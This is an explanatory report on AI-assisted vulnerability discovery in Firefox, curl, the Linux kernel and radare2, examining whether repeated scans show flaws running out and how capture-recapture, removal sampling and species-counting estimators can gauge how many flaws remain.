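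Some large organizations already patch far more vulnerabilities than they used to. Oracle patched 1,449 in its July 2026 update, up from 309 in July 2025. The Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand in one month, according to Horne. These figures show that patching can grow quickly when enough people work on it, but not whether the organizations are keeping up with discovery.

A backlog is temporary only if maintainers fix reports faster than new ones arrive. If new reports from Anthropic fell to five a day and maintainers fixed 20 a day, they would clear the 4,458 open reports in about 300 days. If reports kept arriving at 21 a day, 20 fixes a day would never clear the backlog, even though maintainers would be working about six times as fast as they do now.

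For software with paid developers and automatic updates, such as Firefox, the view that the harm is temporary is more convincing. But people who use abandoned libraries, or devices whose makers no longer issue updates, may never receive a fix, however long the finder waits before publishing. For them, a newly published flaw is a lasting danger unless they can isolate the device, turn off the vulnerable feature, or replace the library or device.

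## What repeated scans of the same code show

If the supply of findable flaws is shrinking, repeated searches of the same code should start to find nothing new. A search reaches saturation when continuing it on the same code with the same method yields almost nothing new. Many flaws can remain at that point, because saturation applies only to the method used.

Suppose weekly scans of the same program find six vulnerabilities in the first week, two in the second and none in the third. The program may now be secure, the scans may have covered only one part of it and missed vulnerabilities elsewhere, or the third scan may have been too short to find any.

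Repeated scans of the same code can find fewer flaws because few are left, because the method has found what it can, or because the team has spent less effort. Effort is the easiest to check. If a team finds 50 flaws with 100 hours of computing and then five with ten hours, its findings have dropped by 90%, but both scans found one flaw every two hours. To learn whether few flaws are left or the method has found what it can, the team has to search the code in a different way.

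### Firefox

The early Firefox scans showed no sign that flaws were running out. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Claude Opus 4.6 found 14 high-severity flaws in two weeks, almost a fifth as many as Mozilla fixed in all of 2025. Mythos Preview's 271 bugs followed in April, found with a new harness and far more computing power.

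On October 27, Mozilla released Firefox 159 with fixes for 167 vulnerabilities. TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) attributes all 167 discoveries to OpenAI's tools in its headline, but only "dozens" in its text.

OpenAI also claims fewer than 167. It says its security model GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws, which Mozilla rated high severity, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Even if Mozilla fixed all 81 in Firefox 159, they would be just under half of the 167.

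Over several releases, Mozilla has also been fixing flaws reported by OpenAI. Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026), published two weeks earlier, credits Amy Burnett of OpenAI with reporting several high-severity flaws, most of them in the JavaScript engine. Many other entries credit Mozilla itself. Mozilla (2026) had already credited Burnett in August for flaws fixed in Firefox 154.

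OpenAI also says it showed that 30 known Firefox issues were more severe than people had thought, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). Such results can raise the number of serious flaws on record without anyone finding a new one.

The published totals are also misleading because Mozilla changed how it counts. Its advisory for Firefox 150 in April had 41 CVE entries, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Mozilla Firefox* (2026) lists 42 for June 16, when Firefox 152 came out. Three of April's entries together covered 316 bugs, but by October every bug had its own entry, so the rise to 167 entries that month doesn't show that the number of flaws quadrupled.

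Mozilla also shortened the time between Firefox releases, from four weeks for Firefox 150 to two weeks now (OpenNET, *Релиз Firefox 159*, 2026). The table adjusts for both changes.

| | Firefox 150 (April) | Firefox 159 (October) |
|---|---|---|
| Published CVE entries | 41 | 167 |
| Entries if every bug has its own | About 354 | 167 |
| Weeks since the previous version | 4 | 2 |
| Entries per week | About 89 | About 84 |

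So Mozilla was fixing flaws at about the same rate in both periods. This comparison is rough, and both releases were probably unusual. Mozilla had been preparing many of the April fixes for more than four weeks, and OpenAI's reports may have increased the October total.

The new flaws don't seem to be less serious either. Mozilla rated 66% of Mythos Preview's 271 bugs high severity, 30% moderate and 4% low. In Firefox 159, Mozilla rated 108 flaws high (65%), 52 moderate (31%) and seven low (4%), according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026).

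Firefox therefore showed no clear sign of running out of flaws by October. The advisories list the component and severity of each flaw but not its age, so they don't show how many of the 167 flaws Mythos Preview missed in its April search and how many developers have added since.

A future fall in Mozilla's numbers would need the same careful interpretation. Braun and Kerschbaumer point out that vendors don't have to assign CVEs to flaws they find themselves, so a vendor's total could drop because it stopped publishing CVEs for those flaws.

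### curl

Curl is a better place to look for saturation because people have searched it so thoroughly. Before Mythos Preview, the project had used AI tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI. According to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), these tools led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months, including fixes for probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities.

The Mythos scan in May covered 178,000 lines of code and found one confirmed low-severity vulnerability and about twenty ordinary bugs. Stenberg had expected a long list. He concluded that the model was at most slightly better than earlier tools, but noted that those tools had "many more and easier bugs to find". The small yield is therefore weak evidence about the model's ability, since any tool run later would have found less.

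The result may not mean that curl was nearly clean, although the scan found no memory errors and the AI-written report gave a plausible reason for that. Curl's developers have limited how far its buffers can grow, how large a number it will accept and how much data a server can send back. These limits block whole classes of mistake, much as the frozen prototypes did in Firefox.

But the model checked its candidate vulnerabilities by reading the source code again, whereas Mozilla's agents had to make the browser fail. The report also began by describing curl as one of the most thoroughly tested C programs in existence and predicting that there would be little to find in its most heavily used parts. The scan found nothing in those parts, but this prediction may have led the model to search them less thoroughly, so the result is weaker evidence that they are secure.

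Later searches found more flaws, including the high-severity flaw in September and the 41 real flaws in OSS-Scanner's November batch. Although the code had undergone six more months of repairs by then, that batch alone contained about twice as many real flaws as the May scan had found.

AISLE says that it has since found the oldest vulnerability ever reported in curl. If so, the flaw was already there during every earlier AI scan, including AISLE's own, and all of those tools missed it. A flaw's age is useful evidence because only a flaw that was already present during a scan can show that the scan missed something.

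In May, Stenberg thought that new flaws were slowly becoming harder to find but that there were more to come. He received further reports of suspected problems while drafting the article. The later results support both parts of his view. Researchers keep finding flaws in curl, but most are minor. Serious flaws may be running out, although the one in September is a reason for caution.

### The Linux kernel

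Researchers at Arizona State University got very different vulnerability counts for the Linux kernel by changing how they searched it. Yan Shoshitaishvili, an associate professor there, described the work in an August keynote at the Black Hat security conference. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026*, by Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET, summarizes it.

1. Shoshitaishvili and his undergraduate students first used earlier generations of OpenAI's GPT models and found about 300 flaws. Their benchmark was 479, the number that The Washington Post had reported for Mythos.
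2. They attributed the gap to the workflows that Mythos used, meaning the way it organized the search. They built similar workflows around three GPT models and found about 600 flaws.
3. They then trained the models on the properties of known vulnerabilities and found about 1,000.

If the team had stopped at 300 because it was finding no new flaws, it might have concluded that the kernel had few left. If the final total is right, the team's first method had found at most 30% of the flaws that its last method could find. By the same reasoning, the 479 flaws credited to Mythos are at most 48% of the two groups' combined total of at least 1,000.

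These shares are upper limits. If none of the 479 were among the 1,000, the two groups found 1,479 flaws in total, and Mythos found only 32% of them. Anscombe's account doesn't give the overlap, which would be more informative than either total. It also doesn't give the number of flaws the kernel's developers have confirmed. The team was finding flaws faster than it could research and report them, so many may still be unconfirmed.

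Some of the increase from 300 to 600 could also have come from searching for longer rather than from better methods. A workflow that has several models check different parts of the kernel normally uses more computing than a single pass by one model, and the account doesn't give the cost of each stage. Training on known vulnerabilities probably helps most with flaws that resemble them, so even the last method may have missed unusual ones.

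OpenAI has published a larger number for the kernel. EconoTimes reports that GPT-6 Cyber "reproduced" 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities, which presumably means it triggered flaws already on record. The figure therefore measures something different from the Arizona State series and shouldn't be added to it.

### radare2

OSS-Scanner produced 372 reports on radare2 after the project's maintainer, Pancake, had fixed all the bugs that OpenAI's security program, Daybreak, turned up early in 2026. Pancake had received early access to Daybreak and had also used static analysis and fuzzing on the project for years.

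Pancake credits both the model and Anthropic's private harness, which builds radare2 with a memory-error detector, runs it, writes reproducers and verifies the findings. The instructions pancake prepared with another model may also have helped direct the search to obscure parts of the program. The reports covered many kinds of flaw, including faulty permission checks and inputs that make the program request enormous amounts of memory. A tool that looks mainly for memory corruption could have stopped finding new flaws without ever reporting these.

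The 372 reports are less surprising given that Radare2 has more than a million lines of code, which works out to fewer than 0.37 reports per thousand lines. The 41 real flaws that OSS-Scanner found in curl in November work out to about 0.23 per thousand. The two projects may count lines and flaws differently, but code size seems to explain most of the difference between the two totals.

OSS-Scanner hadn't exhausted radare2 either, since pancake's search for similar bugs, a different method again, turned up many more.

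### New flaws in new code

Developers also keep changing the code, which complicates all these comparisons. Stenberg calculates that curl's developers have written and rewritten each line of its current code 4.14 times on average. AI tools now review proposed changes to curl alongside human reviewers and regularly catch mistakes, but Stenberg says the project still merges new bugs. Qi and colleagues found that repairs can add flaws too.

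New code also makes a steady stream of findings hard to interpret. Suppose a project's developers add 50 flaws a year, search all of the code once a year, and fix what they find. If each search finds half of the flaws present, the number of flaws before each search will settle at 100, and each search will find 50. If each search finds only a tenth, the number will settle at 500, and each search will still find 50. Nobody could tell from the yearly count alone whether 50 flaws or 450 remained after the search.

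The ages of the flaws would distinguish the two projects. If old and new flaws are equally easy to find, 25 of the 50 flaws found each year in the first project would be less than a year old, compared with only five in the second. Curl already asks reporters for the earliest affected version, and a project with records like that could check this fairly easily.

The very old bugs that Mozilla has published show that its old code still contained undiscovered flaws in the spring. But Mozilla selected these examples, so they don't show what share of the total was old.

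The obvious response is to search new code before releasing it, as Mozilla plans to do. Anscombe expects any sensible development team to do the same and thinks this could eventually produce nearly flaw-free software, though he admits he may be too optimistic.

Scanning code changes before release would help, because a flaw that never reaches users needs no CVE, advisory or update. But this catches only the flaws that this year's model can detect. If next year's model is better, it will find some of the rest in code that had passed every check. Projects would then have to rescan their old code with each new model, as well as scan new changes.

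### Whether flaws run out

Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, argued in Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (April 2026) that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now find them all. In his view, software like Firefox is complex but not arbitrarily complex, since it is designed in modules so that people can reason about whether each one is correct. He also noted that elite human researchers could have found every bug that Mythos Preview had found.

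Attackers have long benefited from bugs that people can find but automated tools miss. An attacker could spend months of expert work finding just one. Holley argues that if machines can find every bug that people can, each one will take little effort to find and attackers will lose that advantage.

The security researcher Jonathan Spring reached nearly the opposite conclusion before these models existed. In *An analysis of how many undiscovered vulnerabilities remain in information systems* (2023), he found no reason to believe that the supply of vulnerabilities is limited in practice. He bases his argument on a well-known result in the theory of computing that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program will ever behave in a particular way. He therefore recommends putting effort into fast patching and into systems that can withstand an attack, because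 finding and removing flaws one at a time will never eliminate them all.

The two claims conflict less than they seem to. A single version of Firefox has a limited amount of code, so Holley is right that its defects are finite, but there can still be far too many to work through. Spring's theoretical argument rules out a perfect method for all programs but leaves open the possibility of finding nearly all the flaws in one carefully designed program, and developers can prove some small programs correct. The argument is stronger for the world's software as a whole, which grows every day and includes much that nobody designed to be easy to check.

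The number of flaws also depends on what people count as a flaw. Spectre, a flaw in processor design, had existed in chips for many years, but nobody would have counted it before researchers described that kind of attack. Stenberg says that AI tools have so far found new examples of familiar mistakes but no new kinds. If they find a new kind, code that had seemed clean could turn out to have many flaws.

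Andrew Lohn and Krystal Jackson take a middle position in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (2022), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They think people quickly find the easy flaws in a given piece of software, then go on finding a few hard ones for a very long time.

An invented example shows how a long tail can mislead. A program has 100 easy-to-find flaws, each with a 50% chance of being detected in any one scan, and 1,000 hard-to-find flaws, each with a 1% chance. The project fixes every flaw it finds before scanning again.

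| Scan | Easy flaws found | Hard flaws found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| 2 | 25 | 10 | 35 |
| 5 | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| 10 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

After ten scans, the project has found only about 196 of the 1,100 flaws, or 18%. By then, findings per scan have fallen by 85%, which the team could reasonably mistake for a sign that the work is nearly finished. If a new model then raised the chance of finding each hard flaw from 1% to 20%, the next scan would find about 180 more.

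That is roughly what happened in radare2 when a second tool searched it. The kernel totals fit the same pattern. Curl fits it fairly well too, with hundreds of early fixes followed by a small but persistent number of new findings. These cases don't establish how long new findings will continue. Holley could still be right about Firefox if the next few generations of models find less and less in its older code, but the results up to October don't show that yet.

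Defenders may not need to find every flaw to protect users. A flaw that would take an attacker years of expert work and a large computing budget to find is much less dangerous than one that a cheap model can find overnight. Defenders could gain a great deal by removing every flaw that attackers can currently afford to look for, but they would have to keep doing it because attackers' models improve too.

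### Signs of saturation

Some observations that people might take as evidence of clean code show only that one tool has reached its limit.

| Observation | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The same tool finds nothing on another run | The tool has reached its limit |
| Maintainers have fixed everything that a tool reported | The tool has reached its limit, at most |
| A new model or workflow finds many flaws in old code | The earlier tools had missed a lot |
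| Findings fall after a cut in spending or a change in counting | Nothing about the code |
| Findings become less severe while the effort stays the same | Serious flaws may be running out |
| Separate finders keep reporting the same flaws | Few flaws may be left that such tools can find |
| Nearly all new findings are in recently written code | The old code may be close to clean |
| A different and stronger method finds little, with as much effort | Few flaws are probably left |

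It is easy to read too much into repeated reports of the same flaw. Curl's many duplicates could mean that there is little else to find, but they could also mean that people using similar models are finding the same few flaws and missing many more.

A record of failed attempts can be more informative than an empty list of findings. Mozilla's logs showed agents failing against the frozen prototypes, so the engineers knew that the agents had looked and why they had found nothing. If a tool keeps no such record, an empty list could equally mean that it never tried.

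A project could test for real saturation by keeping a copy of one version of its code. Each time a new model came out, the project would scan the copy with the same budget and fix only the flaws it found, so that new features and changes in spending couldn't affect the result. If several better models in a row found fewer and fewer flaws, the most likely explanation would be that few flaws remained, especially if the models came from different companies and so were less likely to miss the same ones.

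## Estimating how many flaws remain

A fall in new findings can suggest that flaws are running out, but it doesn't show how many are left. Biologists face the same problem when they want to count the frogs in a pond but can catch only some of them. They estimate how many they missed from patterns in their catch.

Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, proposed using these methods to find out whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense, a question Bruce Schneier had asked the year before. Fixing one vulnerability makes a program noticeably safer if it has six, but makes almost no difference if it has 6,000. Engineers had used such estimates for design reviews since the early 1990s, but Geer knew of nobody who had tried them on undiscovered vulnerabilities.

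### Capture-recapture

In Geer's example, a biologist catches 41 frogs, marks them and lets them go. A week later the biologist catches 62 frogs, six of which have marks. Six of the 41 marked frogs is about 15%, so the second catch probably contained about 15% of all the frogs in the pond. That puts the total at about 424 frogs (62 × 41 ÷ 6).

N = n1 × n2 / m = 41 × 62 / 6 ≈ 424

Here N is the estimated total, n1 and n2 are the sizes of the two catches, and m is the number of frogs in both. For software, the catches are two searches of the same code, and m is the number of flaws that both searches find.

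The simple formula tends to give too high a result when the overlap is small. Geer recommends a corrected form, which also works when the overlap is zero:

N = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = 42 × 63 / 7 − 1 = 377

Both results depend heavily on the count of six marked frogs in the second catch. With five, the simple formula would give 508, and with seven it would give 363.

The method also relies on several assumptions, and AI scans can violate all of them. The last two in the table obviously hold when counting frogs.

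| Assumption | Equivalent for software | How AI scans break it |
|---|---|---|
| The population stays the same | Both searches examine the same code | Developers fix old flaws and add new ones between scans |
| Every frog is equally easy to catch | Every flaw is equally easy to find | Models find familiar mistakes often and subtle ones rarely |
| Catching a frog once doesn't change its chance of being caught again | The searches are independent | Similar models find and miss the same flaws |
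| The biologist can recognize a mark | Reviewers can tell when two reports describe one flaw | Models describe the same flaw in different ways |
| Everything in the net is a frog | Every finding is a real flaw | Unchecked candidates include false alarms |

Leverett, Rhode and Wedgbury (2020) note in *Vulnerability Forecasting* that the method estimates the flaws in a static codebase, and that the estimate may be of little value if developers are adding flaws faster than they fix them. This first problem is the easiest to avoid, because researchers can search a saved copy of the code, but the estimate then applies only to that copy.

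### Removal sampling

Projects usually fix flaws as they find them, so a later search can't find the same ones again. Removal sampling uses the drop in findings instead of the overlap. *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, a post by Aggarwal and Singh for HackerOne, gives an example in which one team of testers finds 80 vulnerabilities. The project removes them, and a second team finds 60 with the same effort. The 25% drop suggests that the first team found a quarter of the flaws, which would mean there were 320 to begin with.

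N = n1² / (n1 − n2) = 80² / (80 − 60) = 320

After both searches, 180 would remain. Geer's own example has catches of 78 and then 57 frogs, which gives about 290.

The formula assumes that searches of equal effort always find the same fraction of the flaws present, which may not be true of language models. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) reports tests of several models on files with a known number of vulnerabilities. In C code, Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the flaws in files with a single flaw but only 39% in files with nine. The models tended to stop after finding a few. *MultiVulnBench* (Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues) describes the same problem in a set of 20,000 files.

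Qwen2.5-72B is an old model, but newer ones may behave similarly. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found some instances of a repeated mistake and missed the others.

Removal sampling can greatly overestimate the total when a model stops after reporting a few flaws per file. Suppose 100 files contain nine flaws each, and the model always stops after reporting three per file. The first scan finds 300 flaws, the project fixes them, and the second scan finds another 300. Because the number of findings hasn't dropped, the formula divides by zero, implying an infinite total, although the files originally contained 900 flaws.

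Aggarwal and Singh also give an example, which they call hypothetical, of an AI system that finds 800 flaws on its first pass and 720 on its second, for an estimated total of 8,000. They then say that vulnerabilities were probably always dense. They may be right, but a hypothetical example isn't evidence for that claim.

The example shows that the method is fragile when the second pass finds nearly as many flaws as the first. The estimate would double to 16,000 if the second pass had found 760 flaws, only 40 more, and fall to 4,000 if it had found 640.

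### Counting flaws as species

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) adapts ecologists' methods for counting species to software testing. An ecologist who collects insects in a rainforest will miss many rare species. The number of species that turn up only once is the best clue to how many were missed. The more of these there are, the more likely the next insect is to belong to a new species.

chance that the next find is new ≈ species seen exactly once / all finds so far

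Alan Turing developed this estimate while breaking Enigma codes during the Second World War, and I. J. Good later published it. Suppose repeated AI searches produce 200 confirmed reports, including duplicates, and 30 flaws appear in only one report each. The chance that the next confirmed report describes a new flaw is then about 30/200, or 15%. A team can use this figure to decide whether another run is worth the cost, without knowing the total number of flaws.

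Böhme applied the method to fuzzing. Each input is like an insect, and its species is the path it takes through the program. Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a library that opens images.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths that only one input had taken | 447 | 95 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 1 in 142,000 | 1 in 1.3 million |
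| Expected wait for a new path | About 1.5 minutes | About 15 minutes |

No input had crashed the program, so any crash would have to come from an input that took a new path. The chance that the next input would cause a crash was therefore no higher than the chance that it would take a new path, which was about one in 1.3 million after a day. Böhme argues that testing can show the absence of bugs with a certain likelihood, whereas the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that it can show their presence but never their absence.

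That likelihood applies only to the next input. At AFL's speed, another day of fuzzing would produce more than 120 million inputs. Even at one in 1.3 million, those inputs could reach up to about 90 new paths, any of which might crash the program.

The estimate also covers only inputs that this fuzzer can generate and errors that its detector can recognize. A fuzzer that never produces a valid PDF could run for a year without finding anything, but that would not show how the program handles valid PDFs. Similarly, when a long AI scan produces no new findings, a different method may still find flaws.

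The method assumes that the search doesn't change over time, but AFL keeps successful inputs and builds on them. Ten minutes into the run, Böhme's method predicted that AFL would reach 71.7% of the program's statements after 15 minutes, but it reached 83.3%. Later forecasts were much closer. Switching to a new model or workflow is a far bigger change, so nobody could have predicted the Linux kernel findings at Arizona State University from the team's first 300.

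Ecologists can also estimate the total number of species. A common formula, Chao1, adds a term to the number already seen:

total ≈ species seen + (species seen once)² / (2 × species seen twice)

Statisticians treat the result as a lower bound, because any number of species could be too rare to appear in the sample. But the estimate can still exceed the true total. Böhme's figures for libjpeg-turbo imply an estimate of about 6,400 total paths after 12 hours, 5,200 after 24 hours and 5,408 after a week. By then AFL had found 5,392 paths and was finding very few new ones, so the 12-hour estimate was probably about 1,000 too high.

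### Easy and hard flaws

The most serious error comes from assuming that all flaws are equally easy to find. Suppose two models independently search a program that has 100 easy flaws and 400 hard ones. Each model has a 90% chance of finding any given easy flaw and a 5% chance of finding any given hard one. The table shows the average result.

| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws present | 100 | 400 | 500 |
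| Each model finds | 90 | 20 | 110 |
| Both models find | 81 | 1 | 82 |
| At least one model finds | 99 | 39 | 138 |
| Neither model finds | 1 | 361 | 362 |

The models have found 138 flaws between them, and 362 remain. Capture-recapture puts the total at 110 × 110 / 82, or about 148, which would leave about ten.

The second model found 82 of the first model's 110 flaws, or 75%, and the error arises because the formula assumes it also found 75% of all the flaws in the program. But the first model's list consists mostly of easy flaws, and the second model found only 22% of all 500.

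Removal sampling has the same problem. If the project fixes the first 110 flaws before the second model starts, that model finds nine easy flaws and 19 hard ones. The removal formula then gives 110² / (110 − 28), which is also about 148. The version of Chao's formula that treats each search as one sample gives about 148 too.

A confidence interval doesn't help either, because its calculation assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. The usual 95% interval for this example, about 140 to 156, accounts only for chance in which flaws each model found, so it can make the estimate look more precise than it is.

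Geer describes a partial remedy from a 1993 paper by Scott Vander Wiel and Lawrence Votta, who studied design reviews at Bell Labs. They suggested sorting faults into groups of similar difficulty and estimating the number in each group separately. In the example, this gives the correct totals of 100 easy flaws (90 × 90 / 81) and 400 hard ones (20 × 20 / 1).

However, the estimate of 400 depends on a single flaw that both models found. If they had both found the same two hard flaws, the estimate would fall to 200. If they had found none in common, the formula would give no estimate. Vander Wiel and Votta therefore wanted each group to be large enough to include some faults that more than one reviewer found.

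A team also has to judge which flaws are hard to find without relying on how many models found them. It could, for example, sort flaws by how many functions they involve, but that is only a rough guide to difficulty.

### Models that miss the same flaws

The example assumed that the models search independently, meaning that the second model is no more likely to find a flaw the first model found than any other equally hard flaw. That assumption is generous, because two models trained on much the same code and published vulnerabilities will probably find some of the same hard flaws.

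Suppose each model still finds 20 hard flaws, but 15 of them are the same. The models then share 96 flaws and have found 124 between them. The formula estimates a total of 126, which implies that only two flaws remain, when the true number is 376. As the models become more alike, they find fewer of the program's flaws between them, but the formula makes the search look closer to finished.

Some evidence suggests that different models make similar mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites a study of more than 350 language models, mostly on multiple-choice tests. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more similar errors, so the overlap could grow as models improve. These results may not apply to searching code, which is very different from answering multiple-choice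 questions.

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) offers more direct evidence from C and C++ flaws that four AI tools missed. In 285 of the 307 misses, the tools misunderstood what certain functions do or failed to follow every path through the code. These two weaknesses explained 40 of the 44 misses by OpenAI's Codex and 40 of the 45 by Claude Code. Tools with the same weaknesses probably miss many of the same flaws, although these totals don't prove it.

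Running one model twice is an even weaker test. Cloudflare warns that a single model tends to view code "through the exact same lens". Tal and colleagues at the security company Snyk ran five Claude configurations five times each on small JavaScript programs. Claude Opus 4.6, on its medium setting, matched the same 25 findings on a reference list of 44 in every run. Applying capture-recapture to any two of those runs gives an estimated total of 25 × 25 / 25 = 25 flaws, which would mean that none were left to find.

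Snyk's own scanning tool produced the reference list, so some of the other 19 may not be real vulnerabilities. Still, the perfect agreement between runs shows only that the model was consistent.

The Claude configurations also made 161 distinct reports that weren't on the list, 80 of which appeared in only one of five runs. Counting repeats, there were 355 such reports, so the species method gives an estimated 23% chance that the next one would be new. The same experiment can therefore make the search look complete or far from complete, depending on which findings go into the formula.

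Nobody had systematically checked the extra reports, and a false alarm that appears once looks just like a rare flaw. Frequent reports can be false too. In one program, all 25 runs reported that an attacker could insert commands into a database query, but the code only printed the query and never ran it. In another program, all 25 runs reported a similar problem that was probably real and that Snyk's tool had missed. A team should therefore use only confirmed flaws in these formulas, because otherwise the estimate may count the model's mistakes as flaws.

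### Overlap between real searches

A few published comparisons have enough detail to test capture-recapture. Song's is the most useful because the total is known, with 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Many of the errors were unrelated to security. One model's review found 56 errors and another's found 64, and both models found 35 of the same errors.

*ExploitGym* (2026) measures whether models can exploit flaws they are given rather than find new ones, but its counts can still test the formula. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 147 targets and GPT-5.5 on 117, with 91 in common. Other models and longer runs later raised the total number of targets exploited by at least one model to 239.

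In *Beyond Automation* (2026), human testers who could use language models found 104 distinct flaws, and testers without them found 62. Both groups found 46 of the same flaws. The testers without language models also found some serious flaws that the other group missed.

| Comparison | Found by either | Found by both | Estimated total | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song | 85 | 35 | 102 | 150 |
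| *ExploitGym* | 173 | 91 | 189 | At least 239 |
| *Beyond Automation* | 120 | 46 | 140 | Unknown |

The estimate was too low in both cases where it can be checked. In Song's experiment, the estimate was 17 remaining errors, but there were actually 65. The *ExploitGym* estimate was too low partly because it was based on short runs and checked against longer ones, so it didn't include targets that need more time.

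Song's data also suggest that two reviews by the same model are worse for estimating the total number of errors than two reviews by different models. Together, the same-model reviews found only 64 of the 150 errors, and they shared about 52% of the errors that either one found, compared with 37% to 46% for different models. From these figures, capture-recapture would estimate a total of about 71 errors, less than half the true number.

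The largest set of overlap data comes from *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, in which Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) ran 24 combinations of model and agent software twice each on one real codebase whose vulnerabilities were not public at the time. After removing duplicates, they confirmed 265 security flaws. The most successful combination found 160 (60%) in its two runs, and 38 (14%) were each found by only one model.

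When the same combination was run twice, between 35% and 83% of the flaws found appeared in both runs. Even if the combination with the most findings had also had the least overlap, capture-recapture would have estimated a total of only about 208 flaws. All the combinations together found 265, so a team that relied on two runs of any one combination would have underestimated the total by at least 57. The shortfall is probably larger, because 265 counts only the flaws that were found. Each model also discarded some findings as false, and some of those may have been real.

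A study of a different problem suggests pairing searches that use different kinds of evidence. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used capture-recapture to estimate how many actions by AI agents were missing from every log. Two of the logs tended to lose records at the same time, and the 95% interval from these two alone contained the true number in only 10 of 277 test runs. Adding a different kind of evidence, the final state of the system, raised this to 269. Both figures exclude another 23 runs that failed checks on the test equipment.

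For software, this is a reason to compare a model with a fuzzer or a human reviewer instead of a similar model. Geer suggested using three or more independent tests. With three, a statistician can allow for two of them sharing blind spots, but must still assume that the third is independent of both, which the data can't confirm.

Theodoro also found that the estimates could be wrong without looking less precise. In one simulation, the logs together lost slightly more of the actions that the final state didn't show. The share of intervals containing the true number fell from 95% to 19%, but the intervals barely widened. A team therefore has to judge the estimate by how it ran the searches.

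### When an estimate is usable as a lower bound

An estimate that is usually too low can still be useful. If the estimate from two searches is that 300 flaws remain, the team has good reason to keep looking. An estimate of ten doesn't show that few flaws remain, because the true number could be in the hundreds.

However, some mistakes make the estimate too high to serve as a lower bound. The most important is using searches that look for different kinds of flaws. Suppose one tool looks mainly for memory errors and finds 50 flaws, while another looks mainly for faulty permission checks and finds 40. If only one flaw is on both lists, the formula gives 2,000, even if the program has just 100. The estimate is also too high if the second searcher sees the first one's list and looks for something new.

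Failing to spot duplicates also raises the estimate. If reviewers recognize only half of the flaws that two lists share, the estimate doubles. False alarms raise it too, because they make the lists longer and those on one list often don't match those on the other. Mistaking separate flaws for the same one lowers it.

A capture-recapture estimate is a reasonable lower bound under these conditions:

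- Both searches cover the whole of the same saved copy of the code, and neither has access to the other's results.
- Reviewers confirm every finding and check carefully for duplicates.
- The searches share dozens of flaws, so that one more or one fewer would hardly change the result.
- Any dependence between the searches makes them more likely to find the same flaws, as with two similar models.

Even then, a cautious team should quote the lower end of the confidence interval, since luck can push a single estimate too high.

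The number of distinct confirmed flaws is a safer lower bound, because it requires no assumptions about the flaws that nobody found. In the example with easy and hard flaws, that number is 138, and the capture-recapture estimate is 148. The extra ten are a small gain, given that the estimate could mislead someone into thinking the search is almost complete. Song knew that the reviewers had missed 65 errors, not 17, only because the errors had been planted.

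## Judging whether a list of flaws is complete

Suppose a supplier gives a hospital a list of 170 flaws that an AI tool found in the image library inside its scanners, and says the list is complete. The hospital can run the reproducers to confirm that the 170 flaws are real, but it can't use them to determine whether there are others.

Lbath and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they rated AI systems. Reviewers can check every result a system delivers, but the flaws it misses in real software are unknown, so the team measured the share of delivered results that were correct. Semgrep, which sells code scanners, writes in its post *3.5x more true positives* that low recall "stays invisible until an incident makes it visible".

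### What the list covers

"Complete" means little until the supplier states the limits of the list.

- The list may leave out some of the code. Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026), in *The History Is the Detector*, tested several AI tools on wolfSSL, an encryption library. Four of the flaws that every tool missed were in hand-written assembly code and a header file, which none of the tools could read.
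- It applies to one version. A search of the main branch in March doesn't cover code that developers added in April, or an old release branch that never received a fix.
- It may cover only some kinds of flaw, such as memory errors.
- It may stop at a certain severity. If the tool found a serious flaw but rated it low, a list of "all high-severity flaws" will omit it.
- It assumes something about the attacker. Mozilla counts flaws that are useful only to someone who has already taken over Firefox's sandboxed process. A list that considered only strangers who can send a file would leave them out.

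With these limits stated, the supplier might claim that the list contains every high-severity memory error in the C code of version 4.2 that an attacker could trigger with an image file. This claim is much narrower, but the hospital can test it, because finding one such error missing from the list would disprove it.

### Records of the search

The hospital should ask which files the tool examined, what kinds of flaws it looked for, which model it used and how long it ran. Mozilla, for example, directs its agents to selected files and functions, and said in the spring that it had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden bugs.

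The record should also cover the steps inside the tool. Wu and colleagues at IBM built a tool that turns past security fixes into search rules. It looks for code that matches a rule, removes matches that seem harmless, and has a model judge the rest. They ran it on an old version of Pillow, a Python image library, in which people had since disclosed 21 vulnerabilities. The search missed 14 of them, eight because the tool had no rule for that kind of flaw. The filter then removed two more, which left only five of the 21 for the model to judge.

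A supplier could truthfully say that this tool had scanned all of Pillow. But a list of findings doesn't show where the tool failed to look, even if the supplier commits to the list in advance with something like Anthropic's ledger of hashes.

### Repeated runs of one model

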